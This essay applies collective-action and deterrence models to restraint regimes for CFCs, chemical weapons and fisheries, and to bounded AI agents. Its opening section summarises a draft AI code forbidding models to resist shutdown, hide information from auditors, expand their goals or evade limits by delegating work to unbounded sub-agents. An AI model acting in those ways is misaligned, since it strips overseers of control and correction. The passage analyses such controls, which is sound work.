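# Cheap substitutes, concentrated producers and observable violations as conditions for successful restraint

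## Restraint on a technology, bounded AI agents and the three cases

A restraint regime is a set of rules under which several actors (states, firms or both) hold back from something that each of them could gain by doing. They may give it up altogether, as nearly every state has done with chemical weapons, or agree to do less of it, as fishing nations do when they set catch limits. Some regimes have worked very well, while others have existed for decades as the damage from the activity kept growing.

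Explanations of why restraint on a technology succeeds or fails often cite the same few conditions. It helps if there is an affordable substitute, meaning a permitted product or method that serves most of the same purposes. It also helps if only a few producers make the restricted thing and have some interest in complying, and if violations leave physical traces that outsiders can detect. Whether any of these conditions holds for limits on AI agents is now a fairly practical question, since at least one large company has drafted such limits for its own models.

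### Why holding back is a collective problem

Suppose there are *n* actors, each of whom can use a harmful technology or refrain. Using it brings the user a gain *g*, measured against the best permitted substitute. It also does harm *h* to every actor, the user included. A defector, meaning an actor that breaks the rule or stays outside it while others keep it, comes out ahead by *g* − *h*. If everyone uses the technology, each ends up with *g* − *nh*. A restraint regime has work to do when

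*h* < *g* < *nh*.

The first inequality means that each individual gains by defecting, and the second means that all of them are worse off if everyone defects than if nobody does.

With ten actors, a gain of 5 and a harm of 1, universal restraint leaves everyone at zero. A lone defector gets 4 and the other nine lose 1 each. If all ten defect, each gains 5 and suffers 10, for a net loss of 5. Every actor prefers universal restraint to universal defection, yet each does better by 4 if it defects, whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players. The dilemma disappears outside the range. If *h* is larger than *g*, an actor has reason to stop on its own, and if *nh* is smaller than *g*, everyone is better off without restraint.

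Real cases are more complicated than this. Chemical weapons mostly harm an enemy, and the gain from having them depends on what the enemy has. In fishing, one fleet can catch what another leaves in the water, so restraint by some fleets increases what the rest gain by defecting.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, sees the same structure in advanced AI. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he contrasts an "unbounded" system with AI kept within limits, and warns of a collective action problem because less safe models might develop faster and operate more freely (Suleyman, 2025). In the terms above, speed and freedom of action are the gain *g*. People disagree about the size of *h*. Someone who thinks unlimited agents pose little danger will put *nh* below *g* and see limits as a net loss. Someone who thinks the danger falls heavily on the developer itself may put *h*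 above *g*, in which case caution is just self-interest. The case for a regime among developers requires *g* to lie between *h* and *nh*. Nobody has measured *h* for AI the way chemists measured what chlorine does to ozone.

### Limits on aims and limits on powers

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as running code, sending messages or spending money. An unbounded agent pursues its goal as far as its abilities allow. The makers or users of a bounded agent have deliberately limited its aims, effort, permissions or running time. Some of these limits change what the agent tries to achieve, and others change only what it can do.

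Satisficing, the older way to limit an aim, means choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word in the 1950s. An agent told to cut a firm's computing bill by 10% would stop searching once it found a plan that saves 10%. The threshold excludes poor plans but still allows extreme ones, such as saving the 10% by deleting the backups.

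Quantilizing addresses that weakness by choosing plans at random. The designer starts with a base distribution, which is the range of plans a trusted source, such as a careful employee, might try, each with its probability. The agent ranks those plans by expected result, keeps the top plans that together hold a fraction *q* of the probability, and draws one of them at random. Because the remaining plans hold a fraction *q* of the original probability, no plan can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was before. With *q* at 1%, a disastrous plan that the employee would try one time in a million comes up at most one time in ten thousand. Expected harm is likewise at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the base distribution, and the agent performs less well than it could because it usually passes over the best plan it has found.

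Limits on powers are more familiar, because employers already use them on people. They include permissions (an agent may read invoices but not pay them), budgets of money or compute (the chips and processing power that AI models run on), a maximum running time, and human approval before certain steps. Such a limit constrains even an agent with bad aims, as long as the agent cannot get around it. A limit on aims, if it works, holds even when the surrounding controls fail, but the producer, meaning the developer of the underlying model, has to build it in, and it is hard to know whether the attempt succeeded. The deployer, meaning the firm or person that puts the agent to work, can set most of the limits on powers.

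Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft that the company opened to six weeks of public consultation on 14 September 2026, contains both. Most of its concrete clauses concern powers, and *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) picks out the main ones. Autonomous work must have an agreed stopping condition, after which a model may not continue or restart without renewed authorisation. A model with system-level access should have the minimum privilege. It must never resist interruption or shutdown, or hide information from human auditors. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that a model may not expand the goals an operator has set, and that any sub-agent it uses must operate under at least the same limits. Without the clause on sub-agents, a bounded agent could evade its limits by handing the job to an unbounded one.

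The draft also requires a model to fail a task if it could succeed only by meaningfully violating the code. The model may still look for the best result it can get within the rules, so this is neither satisficing nor quantilizing. An unbounded agent has reason to treat a rule as an obstacle to its goal, but Microsoft's clause ranks a success that depends on breaking the rule below a failure. Hennis warns that a model that refuses to finish a job may be working as designed, and that whoever runs the service desk should know this before the users find out.

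It is a proposed norm, though, and a narrow one. It covers Microsoft's own MAI models but not the models from other developers that Microsoft hosts. Microsoft does not yet train on it, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The company describes the document as a north star and makes no guarantee about how its models perform today. In any case, one company's rules for its own products do not make a restraint regime, because rivals can still sell less restrained agents. Microsoft would be holding back alone, which is the position that leaves an actor worst off in the ten-player example.

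### The ozone, chemical weapons and fisheries regimes

The Montreal Protocol restricts the production and consumption of substances that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. Governments signed the protocol in 1987 and it took effect in 1989. Every UN member state has since joined. Developed countries had to stop making CFCs for most uses by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. In January 2023 the UN Environment Programme reported that nearly 99% of banned ozone-depleting substances had been phased out. The atmosphere responds slowly because CFCs last for decades, but its level of ozone-destroying chlorine is falling. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its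 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) dates the treaty's entry into force to 1997 and counts 193 member states. Those states have declared 72,304 metric tonnes of chemical weapons, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles that then remained. But destroying all declared weapons eliminates a country's whole arsenal only if its declaration is honest, and Syria's was not. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. In March 2026 the OPCW (2026), which carries out the treaty's inspections, repeated that Syria's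 first declaration had been neither accurate nor complete, and listed four investigations that identified the Syrian armed forces as users of chemical weapons. A month later the OPCW (2026) estimated that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme; its staff had visited 20 since March 2025, after the fall of the Assad government. A search reported by Space War found dozens of undeclared bombs, rockets and other munitions. Inspectors have also verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, which L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* describes as the first such step in Syria since 2014.

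No single treaty governs fishing. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, in force since 1994, gives coastal states control of fishing out to 200 nautical miles. Regional bodies set rules for stocks that cross borders or live on the high seas, and a UN agreement on such stocks took effect in 2001. The rules limit catches, gear and seasons but don't aim to end fishing. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) counts a stock as overfished when the mass of living fish falls below 80% of the level that would support the largest catch sustainable indefinitely, according to Down To Earth's *UNOC3*. In its report of June 2026, the FAO put 62.4% of stocks at sustainable levels and the other 37.6% as overfished. The sustainable share two years earlier was 64.5%, according to the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which certifies fisheries. The MSC (2026) also notes that the FAO used a new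 method and assessed more stocks, which may explain some of the drop. The long-term decline is clearer, since the FAO's figure for 1974 was about 90%. Large stocks do better than small ones. In the FAO's 2025 review of 2,570 stocks, the source of the 64.5% figure, sustainable stocks supplied 77.2% of the fish landed, according to Farming News' *FAO releases the most detailed global assessment of marine fish stocks*.

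### Measuring success and scoring the conditions

People who call an agreement successful may mean that it exists and has many members, that its members obey it, or that the harm it was meant to reduce has fallen.

| Regime | Does an agreement exist? | Do the parties comply? | Has the harm fallen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes, with every UN member state | Almost always | Yes; ozone-destroying chlorine is declining |
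| Chemical weapons | Yes, with 193 states | Mostly; Syria is the gravest known breach | Largely; declared stockpiles are gone, but attacks have occurred since 1997 |
| Fisheries | Yes, many, with uneven coverage | Varies widely by fishery | No, taking the world as a whole; the overfished share has grown |

Success here means that the harm has fallen. Counting treaties instead would make fisheries look like a success. Compliance is a better test, but negotiators can secure it by asking for very little. If they set a catch limit well above what biologists advise, every fleet can stay within it while the stock collapses. Compliance still matters because regimes reduce harm through it, and a fall in harm counts in a regime's favour only if the regime helped to cause it. That is easier to show for CFCs than for chemical weapons, which many armies had come to see as having limited military use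 before they gave them up.

The global answer for fisheries also leaves out successes. *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026* (Wyke, 2026) stresses the gap between well-managed fisheries with healthy stocks and the rest. Wyke wrote it for the MSC, which has a stake in that message, but the gap means that "fisheries" is too broad a category for some comparisons. Restraint on fishing can work, so an explanation that rules it out would be wrong.

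The scores of strong, partial and weak apply to the conditions, not the outcomes. A condition is strong if it held from the start of the regime. It is partial if it held only for some uses or actors, or if governments or firms had to build it after the talks began. It is weak if it did not hold. The scale takes timing into account because a regime that lasts tends to produce its own conditions. Once a ban is credible, firms invest in substitutes and governments pay for monitoring. If the conditions were scored as they look today, they would be strong wherever restraint had worked, and the scores would explain little about why it worked. Even with the timing right, three cases are too few to show that the conditions cause success. Bounded AI agents have no outcome to compare yet, so their scores can only describe where a regime would have to start.

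## How substitutes, producer numbers and detection change the incentive to cheat

The ten actors who each gained 4 by defecting had no inspectors to fear and no penalty to pay. With both in place, the simplest rule is that an actor complies when

*G* ≤ *pL*.

*G* is what it gains by defecting, minus the harm it does to itself (4 for each of those ten), *p* is the probability of detection, and *L* is what it loses if inspectors catch it.

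The rule comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person offends when the expected return exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Suppose an offence earns *Y*, the best lawful alternative earns *A*, and the offender pays a penalty *L* with probability *p*. Someone indifferent to risk will offend if *Y* − *pL* > *A*, or equivalently if the gain *G* = *Y* − *A* is greater than *pL*. A better lawful alternative reduces *G*, so it deters offending even if enforcement stays the same.

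An affordable substitute lowers *G*, the gain from cheating. Having few producers raises *p*, the chance of detection, because the same inspectors can visit each one more often. *G* is also lower for a producer that benefits from compliance, for example by selling the substitute. Physical traces of cheating raise *p* regardless of the number of producers, as long as somebody can watch for them from a distance.

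### A worked example

Suppose a producer gains 10 by cheating and loses 40 if caught. Each year, inspectors check 10 different producers, chosen at random, and find any violation at those they check. A producer has no incentive to cheat if the probability of detection is at least 0.25.

| Case | Gain | Detection probability | Expected loss | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 producers | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | Comply |
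| 4,000 producers | 10 | 0.0025 | 0.1 | Cheat |
| 4,000 producers and a substitute | 2 | 0.0025 | 0.1 | Cheat |
| 4,000 producers and remote sensing | 10 | 0.3 | 12 | Comply |

The substitute cuts the gain from cheating by four-fifths, but ten checks a year still cannot deter cheating among 4,000 producers. Ten checks are enough for up to 400/*G* producers, which is 40 without the substitute (*G* = 10) and 200 with it (*G* = 2). Policing 4,000 producers would take 1,000 checks a year without the substitute and 200 with it. Remote sensing is enough without the substitute because its detection probability does not fall as the number of producers rises, though the expected penalty of 12 is only slightly above the gain of 10.

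A government can also deter cheating by raising the penalty. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government saves money by catching very few of them and punishing those few very heavily. With 4,000 producers and no sensing, the penalty would have to be 4,000, or 400 times the gain. Many firms would go bankrupt long before they had paid that much.

The threshold is lower if a violator who is caught also loses the gain, as in the arms control model in *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004). A producer then has no incentive to cheat when *p* is at least *G*/(*G* + *L*), which is 0.2 in the example instead of 0.25, so ten checks are enough for 50 producers. According to *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, inspectors should spread their effort across the parties if each extra hour adds less to the chance of detection than the hour before.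 If each hour adds more, they should pick one party at random and concentrate on it.

A violation usually earns more the longer it runs, so slower detection increases the gain from cheating. Avenhaus also models a facility that faces a thorough check at the end of the year, certain to find any violation. If the penalty is 40 and cheating earns 10 a year, the year-end check is enough to deter it. If cheating earns 60 a year, the violator comes out ahead after eight months, so inspectors have to arrive before then. The damage to others may grow on a different timescale from the violator's profit, so *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a critical time, the longest that a violation can go unnoticed before the agreement has failed in its purpose.

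### Barrett's theory of self-enforcing agreements

A court can impose *L* within a country, but no court can make a sovereign state join a treaty, and international courts have little power to make it obey one. The members therefore have to penalise cheating themselves. Often they can do so only by abandoning their own restraint, which hurts them too. An agreement is self-enforcing if, without outside enforcement, members keep it because leaving or cheating would make them worse off. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett found that when many countries share a resource, such treaties improve little on what the countries would do anyway.

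Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997) contains a simpler version. If *z* countries hold back, a country that defects receives *bz* and a country that holds back receives −*c* + *dz*. In the simplest linear case *b* equals *d*, so a country that holds back loses *c* and gives every country, itself included, a benefit *b*. Here *c* and *b* correspond to the gain *g* and the harm *h* in the ten-actor example, and with *N* countries the dilemma again exists only when *b* < *c* < *Nb*.

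A group of *k* members gains by holding back together only if *bk* is greater than *c*. The stable agreement therefore has the smallest whole number of members greater than *c*/*b*. If one member left, the rest would have no reason to continue, so nobody wants to leave. Another member would lose *c* by joining and gain only *b*, so nobody else wants to join. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, set *b* at 1 and assume that members who exactly break even still hold back. On that assumption, the agreement has the smallest whole number of members that is at least *c*/*b*, which differs only when *c*/*b* is a whole number.

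In one of Barrett's cases, each of five countries can hold back at a cost of 4, which gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 3. Two countries join the agreement, because two is the smallest whole number above 4/3. Each member gets a net payoff of 2, and each of the three outsiders gets 6. If a member left, its partner would stop holding back too, and the leaver's payoff would drop from 2 to 0. An outsider that joined would drop from 6 to 5. The agreement is therefore stable, but its total payoff is 22, compared with 55 under full participation.

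In another case the benefit is 1 and the cost is 149. If the world has 150 countries, all of them must join, and they do. Each receives 150 at a cost of 149. If one country left, the others would no longer have a net gain or any reason to continue, and everyone knows this. The threat of collapse is believable because so little would be lost. Barrett concludes that a treaty can sustain full cooperation among many countries only when they gain very little from cooperating.

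Members could try a harsher threat, such as ending cooperation permanently after a single violation, but they would not want to carry it out. Once the violation was over, they would do better to forgive it and start again, and a potential violator can foresee this. Small groups can make serious threats more easily. The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 had four parties. According to FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, if they could not agree on a remedy for a violation, any of them could give notice and end the whole treaty nine months later. Open hunting would then have resumed, harming all four.

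A cheap substitute lowers *c*, but it can also shrink the agreement. If the cost in the 150-country example falls from 149 to 10.5, the stable agreement shrinks from 150 members to 11. The total gain still rises from 150 to about 1,530, because restraint by those 11 countries costs so much less, but this is only 7% of the roughly 20,900 that full participation would bring. If the cost falls below 1, each country's own benefit exceeds its cost, and all 150 hold back without a treaty. Cheap abatement can therefore make a treaty easy to sign because the signatories would have acted anyway.

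This is roughly how Barrett explains the ozone regime, which otherwise looks like a counterexample. FAO cites a 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that meeting the Montreal Protocol's obligations would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion, even if no other country did the same. If other countries took part, the benefits rose to about $3.6 trillion. On those figures alone, the protocol may have added little to what countries would have done without it, but it probably added more, because the American calculation did not apply everywhere. Barrett later described the challenge as making a ban attractive to poorer countries and keeping production from moving to non-members. The protocol addressed these problems with payments and trade penalties, which are one way to raise *L*.

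The predicted size of a stable agreement also depends on the shape of the cost curve. In Karp and Simon's model, countries choose how much to cut. If each country would make some cuts alone, benefits are linear, and the cost of each additional unit of cuts rises at a steady or increasing rate, a stable agreement never has more than three members. But costs often behave differently when countries can combine several technologies, and in some of those cases a cheaper technology enlarges the agreement, potentially to any size. A substitute may therefore strengthen or weaken a treaty, depending on which cuts it makes cheaper.

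### Arms deals without inspections

Barrett assumes that everyone can see what everyone else is doing. Among military rivals that is usually the main difficulty. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model two states in a dispute. State B may secretly invest in new arms. State A watches B, and can reward restraint with a better settlement or respond to arming with war or an arms race. A deal that relies only on A's own intelligence, with no inspections, is possible if and only if

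*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ −*k* + *δλ*[*W* − *V*].

The symbols have these meanings:

- *δ* is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which both states multiply any payoff that arrives one period later.
- *λ* is the chance that one period's attempt to arm succeeds.
- *τ* is the chance that A's intelligence notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- *S* is the surplus from the deal, meaning the total value the two states share under it minus what they would have between them if it collapsed.
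- *k* is what one attempt costs B.
- *W* is what B could expect from a conflict once it has the new arms.
- *V* is what B receives if A catches it and the deal collapses.

The inequality restates the compliance rule with its two sides swapped. The right side is B's gain from defection, which is the chance of winning the advantage *W* − *V*, less the cost of trying. The left side is B's expected loss. B forfeits the surplus if the attempt succeeds, because new arms become visible at once, or if it fails and A notices.

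Suppose *δ* is 0.9, *λ* and *k* are both 0.1, and *S* is 0.5. If the new arms would improve B's position by 2, the right side is 0.08 and the deal holds as long as A notices at least 9% of failed attempts. If they would improve it by 4, the right side is 0.26 and A must notice about 53%. This is why Coe and Vaynman expect a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a cap of zero, because a few hidden bombs change the balance far less under the higher cap. Distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell a forbidden use of a technology from a permitted one, enters through *τ*. Coe and Vaynman compare warships, which are large and look unlike civilian ships, with cyber weapons, which are neither large nor easy to tell from civilian technology.

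If *τ* is too low, B can raise it by admitting inspectors. When inspections reveal only whether B is complying, some level of inspection always makes a deal possible, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A learns of any cheating immediately and can respond at least as well as it could without a deal. The deal also saves both sides the cost of arming and of responding to it.

Real inspectors may also learn where a base is vulnerable, how few shells are in the depot or where the head of state sleeps. This creates a transparency-security trade-off, in which monitoring strong enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that a rival can exploit. Inspections must be intrusive enough to deter B from cheating, but not so revealing that A would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the bargain. If even the least intrusive inspections that would satisfy A reveal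 more than B can safely show, no deal is possible.

### Evidence from Iraq and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself rather than hidden weapons. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors had reason to search his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but a search would also have revealed how his guards protected him. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that the inspectors' requests posed to the regime. Almost all the obstructed visits were to sites connected to his security.

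That is strong evidence about Iraq's motive. Coe and Vaynman also argue that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003, because Iraq could have accepted whatever inspections the United States required. This claim is harder to establish because it assumes that a government trying to remove Saddam would have settled for disarming him.

American officials recognised the trade-off early in the Cold War. In 1951 a CIA estimate warned that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but would expose more American secrets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with inspectors on the ground. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections themselves. By the time of the SALT I agreements of 1972, satellites could count missile silos and submarines, so neither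 side needed inspectors. The negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles, because launchers were what the satellites could see. Satellites may not be the whole explanation, though. As Coe and Vaynman mention in their appendix, a freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers of weapons. (Limits on battleships between the world wars worked without inspections for a similar reason, since spies could easily see the ships under construction.)

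The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles is a better test, because the weapons stayed the same while the proposed inspections changed. The missiles travelled on mobile launchers, which could move at night and evade satellites. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, but dropped the demand after its officials considered what Soviet inspectors might see in American factories. One Soviet plant made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages. American engineers therefore designed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that could measure the second stage through the closed canister. It could identify a banned missile while revealing little about the permitted one. Soviet leaders came to regard the inspections as fairly harmless, and the treaty went ahead.

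### What the models leave out

States comply with most of the treaties they sign, and few treaties contain penalties. The legal scholars Chayes and Chayes took this to mean that states obey because international custom requires it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that compliance is high because states rarely promise anything difficult. Barrett examined what would happen if Chayes and Chayes were right and every member always complied. In the linear case the stable agreement was no larger, because custom requires states to keep the treaties they join but does not require them to join any. The compliance rule also covers some of what people call norms, though not a government that obeys simply because it thinks cheating is wrong. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), Barrett notes that a state with a reputation for breaking agreements may find it harder to make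 new ones, and that disadvantage is part of *L*.

Each model leaves out domestic politics by treating a state as a single actor with one set of interests. Coe and Vaynman argue that disputes between hawks and doves hold up arms control only because the trade-off exists, since otherwise everyone could agree to the inspections that hawks want. Their account of the missile treaty seems to conflict with this. Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. If the leaders were right, an interest group had been helping to block inspections that posed little military danger.

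In the basic models, inspectors miss violations but never accuse the innocent. Suppose the remote sensing in the worked example also causes 5% of complying producers to receive the full penalty of 40. A complying producer then expects to lose 2. A cheating producer expects to gain 10 and lose 12, which is also a net loss of 2, so compliance has no advantage, and 200 innocent producers are penalized each year. Avenhaus finds that inspectors can still secure compliance in some cases if they commit in advance to a suitable false-alarm rate, because a test that raises more alarms also misses fewer violations. Misreading a rival's motives is harder to correct. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that each state knows how much the other stands to lose from inspections, but American officials largely failed to see what Saddam feared and took his obstruction as a sign of guilt.

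Becker assumes that offenders respond to incentives on the whole, even if they lack perfect knowledge and don't make rapid calculations. Even so, the expected-penalty rule treats a 25% chance of losing 40 as equal to a 0.25% chance of losing 4,000. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence, and explains this by supposing that offenders like risk. Another explanation is that people ignore penalties they have never seen imposed. If either explanation is right, heavier penalties are a poor replacement for detection.

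## Substitutes for CFCs, chemical weapons and wild fish

How much a substitute reduces *G*, the gain from cheating, depends on what people wanted the restricted thing for. CFCs had many uses, and they were easy to replace in some and hard to replace in others.

### CFCs, use by use

CFCs were easy to replace in aerosol sprays. After chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, American consumers cut their purchases of sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the US government banned CFC propellants in nonessential products. Manufacturers turned to pump sprays, roll-on deodorants and cheap hydrocarbon propellants such as butane. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) reports that American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95%, at little cost. Replacing CFCs in asthma inhalers took much longer, because a drug has to work with its propellant and regulators have to approve the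 combination. American pharmacies could sell CFC versions of the most common inhaler until the end of 2008.

Foams and refrigeration each accounted for about a quarter of world CFC consumption, and solvents for about a sixth. Expert panels of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reviewed every use in 1989, two years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) and *Report of the Panel for Economic Assessment* (1989) distinguish substitutes that were ready from those that were still forecast. The HCFCs and HFCs in the table are chemical relatives of CFCs that contain hydrogen. HCFCs have less chlorine than CFCs, and HFCs have none.

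| Use | Main replacements | Readiness in 1989 | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosols | Pumps, roll-ons, hydrocarbon propellants | Ready, except for some medical sprays | Close to zero |
| Foams | HCFCs, later hydrocarbons | Cuts of 60–70% feasible by 1993 and nearly 100% by 1995, if new HCFCs arrived | Noticeable for some foams, where CFCs were a larger part of the price |
| Solvents | Water, alcohol, plant-based cleaners, processes that need no cleaning | Enough options to end all use by 2000 | Varied widely |
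| Refrigeration and air conditioning | HFCs and HCFCs | Possible in many new designs; up to 15–20 years to replace existing equipment | Highest and most disputed |

UNEP expected different products and processes to meet 60% of the demand for CFCs by 2000 and new chemicals to meet the rest, with HCFCs taking up to 30% of the market and HFCs another 10%. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), which weighed the costs and benefits of the agency's ozone rules, also estimated the savings from using CFCs more sparingly. If garages, hospitals, solvent users, and the makers of aerosols and car air conditioners adopted CFC-saving methods quickly, the cost to American society up to 2000 would fall from $2.9 billion to $1.1 billion, even if everyone else was slow.

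Estimates for refrigeration were much higher. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The High Cost Of Cool*, from a think tank that generally opposes environmental regulation, put the cost of the phase-out for American refrigeration and air conditioning at $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade. The EPA had expected the original protocol, which halved CFC use, to cost the whole country $21 billion. The gap is partly due to speed, since the think tank assumed a complete end to production by 1996, and UNEP's economists had warned that a rapid transition would cost more because owners would have to abandon working equipment. But ten case studies in the World Resources Institute's *Ozone Protection in the United States* found that many American industries dropped CFCs faster than expected, more cheaply, or with greater environmental benefit. These were chiefly studies of success, so they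 can't establish the total cost.

CFCs made up a small part of the price of the finished product, except in a few foams. When a substitute refrigerant cost several times as much, the price of a refrigerator therefore rose by a much smaller proportion. This was a major reason consumers put up with the change.

### The American case for acting alone

Barrett's account of the protocol relies on an EPA estimate in which avoided deaths make up almost all of the benefit to the United States from acting alone. The agency projected that, without controls, ozone loss would cause about 3.7 million extra deaths from skin cancer among Americans born before 2075. It valued each life at $3 million and discounted future benefits at 2% a year. The discount rate matters most. At 6%, the deaths avoided under the full protocol would still be worth about 12 times the cost. If the higher rate cut the benefits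 of acting alone in the same proportion, they would still be more than four times the cost.

The EPA published this analysis almost a year after the signing, but the White House had a shorter one during the negotiations. In a May 1987 memorandum from the Council of Economic Advisers, *Ozone Background Paper*, Thomas Moore (1987) estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 993,000 American deaths. He put the benefits at roughly 100 times the costs, assuming that people did nothing more to protect themselves from the sun. According to Sunstein, the Council's work helped to settle a dispute between the EPA, which wanted strong controls, and the budget office, which doubted them. The two estimates of deaths prevented are far apart, so neither is very reliable as a forecast. But even if the benefits had been a tenth of either estimate, they would still have exceeded the costs.

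Sunstein concludes, much as Barrett does, that the protocol did not solve a prisoner's dilemma, at least for the United States. The country's own emissions harmed it more than it gained by continuing them (*h* was greater than *g*).

One difficulty, which Sunstein partly acknowledges, is that the United States acting alone would mostly have delayed the loss of ozone. The forecast loss by 2050 was 15.7% without controls, 10.4% if only the United States acted and 1.9% under the protocol. By 2100 the figures were 50%, 49% and 1.2%. On the EPA's figures, other countries' participation was worth about $2.2 trillion to the United States, considerably more than its own cuts, so although it had good reason to act alone, it had an even better reason to want a treaty.

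The United States did not do much alone. The EPA proposed a freeze on the remaining uses of CFCs in 1980, but industry blocked it, and no wider limits followed until the Montreal Protocol. The domestic case for cuts was weaker elsewhere. European governments wanted only a freeze, and developing countries did not think cuts would be worthwhile without financial help. Sunstein adds that American producers were more eager to develop substitutes when they could expect to sell them abroad.

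### The order of treaty and substitutes

A common explanation of the ozone regime is that governments found it easy to agree because industry already had substitutes. Sunstein writes that American industry changed its position in 1986, apparently because of progress on safe alternatives. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that advances long before the treaty was signed made policy easier. At the time, European officials suspected that American firms had secretly developed substitutes.

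The explanation is right for aerosols but doubtful for refrigeration, insulating foam and many solvents. Chemists had known the relevant molecules since the 1930s, and one of them, HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production. But before firms could sell a substitute for use in car air conditioners, for example, they still had to test it for toxicity, find a cheap way to produce it, and redesign compressors and seals. Several producers began this work in the late 1970s and gave up in about 1981, because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation.

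In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023), the economist Eugenie Dugoua measured when the work resumed. Dugoua listed 14 molecules that experts had identified as the best candidates, then searched for every known name of each in 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles. In case a rise after 1987 only reflected a general boom in chemistry, Dugoua compared these molecules with hazardous air pollutants, industrial chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that have similar uses but no connection with ozone. The comparison group was the 28 pollutants whose patent or article counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987. Dugoua also adjusted for differences in the documents' subject matter.

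Before the protocol, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 new patents a year. From 1988 to 1992 it appeared in about 21 more a year than expected from the comparison group, an increase of almost 400%. Articles rose by more than 500%. This method counts many patents more than once, because 40% of them mention more than one of the molecules. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 molecules as a single unit and compared it with a weighted blend of pollutants that had matched its earlier path. The increase was then 135% for patents and 177% for articles. These increases are smaller but still large, and they are the better guide to how much additional research there was.

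The study also tests the theory that firms had been hiding substitutes. If they had, then once the treaty created a market they would have rushed to patent them before competitors did, and patents would have jumped in the months after September 1987. Patents instead climbed gradually, and the effect became statistically significant only in 1989. Of the firms that patented substitutes after 1987, 87% had never patented one before. However, DuPont and Allied, the two largest patenters, filed some applications within weeks of the signing, and later inventors cited these heavily. The two firms probably did have a head start on certain technologies.

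The design cannot separate the treaty's effect from those of other CFC-related events at about the same time. In March 1988 scientists firmly attributed the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs, and that news alone might have convinced firms that national bans were coming. Dugoua shows that patents rose just as sharply for substitutes that consumers never encounter, which makes public pressure an unlikely cause, but fear of domestic regulation would have affected those patents too. The estimate also includes the effect of the stricter amendments of 1990 and 1992, so it is best read as the effect of the whole ozone regime, starting with the signing.

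Even so, the evidence suggests that low costs and binding cuts each helped bring about the other. Cheap alternatives for sprays, together with recycling and less wasteful use, made a 50% cut acceptable in 1987, and UNEP's economists agreed that the first half of the reduction would cost little. The binding cut then gave firms a reason to develop the substitutes they had abandoned in 1981. As costs fell, governments were able to agree in 1990 and 1992 to the complete phase-out they had been unable to negotiate in Montreal. Barrett's theory treats costs as fixed, and Dugoua proposes amending it to allow for early cuts that make later ones cheaper, so that a modest treaty can lead to an ambitious one.

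### Methyl bromide

The same protocol worked much more slowly where the substitutes were poorer. Farmers injected methyl bromide into the soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes, and a single treatment killed insects, worms, weeds and fungi. Governments added it to the protocol in 1992 and later set 2005 as the end date for developed countries, but they allowed exemptions for "critical uses" that had no technically and economically feasible alternative. For 2005 the United States obtained an exemption of about 9,550 tonnes, more than a third of what it had used in 1991. California's strawberry growers kept their exemption until 2016. The phase-out does not cover quarantine fumigation of traded goods.

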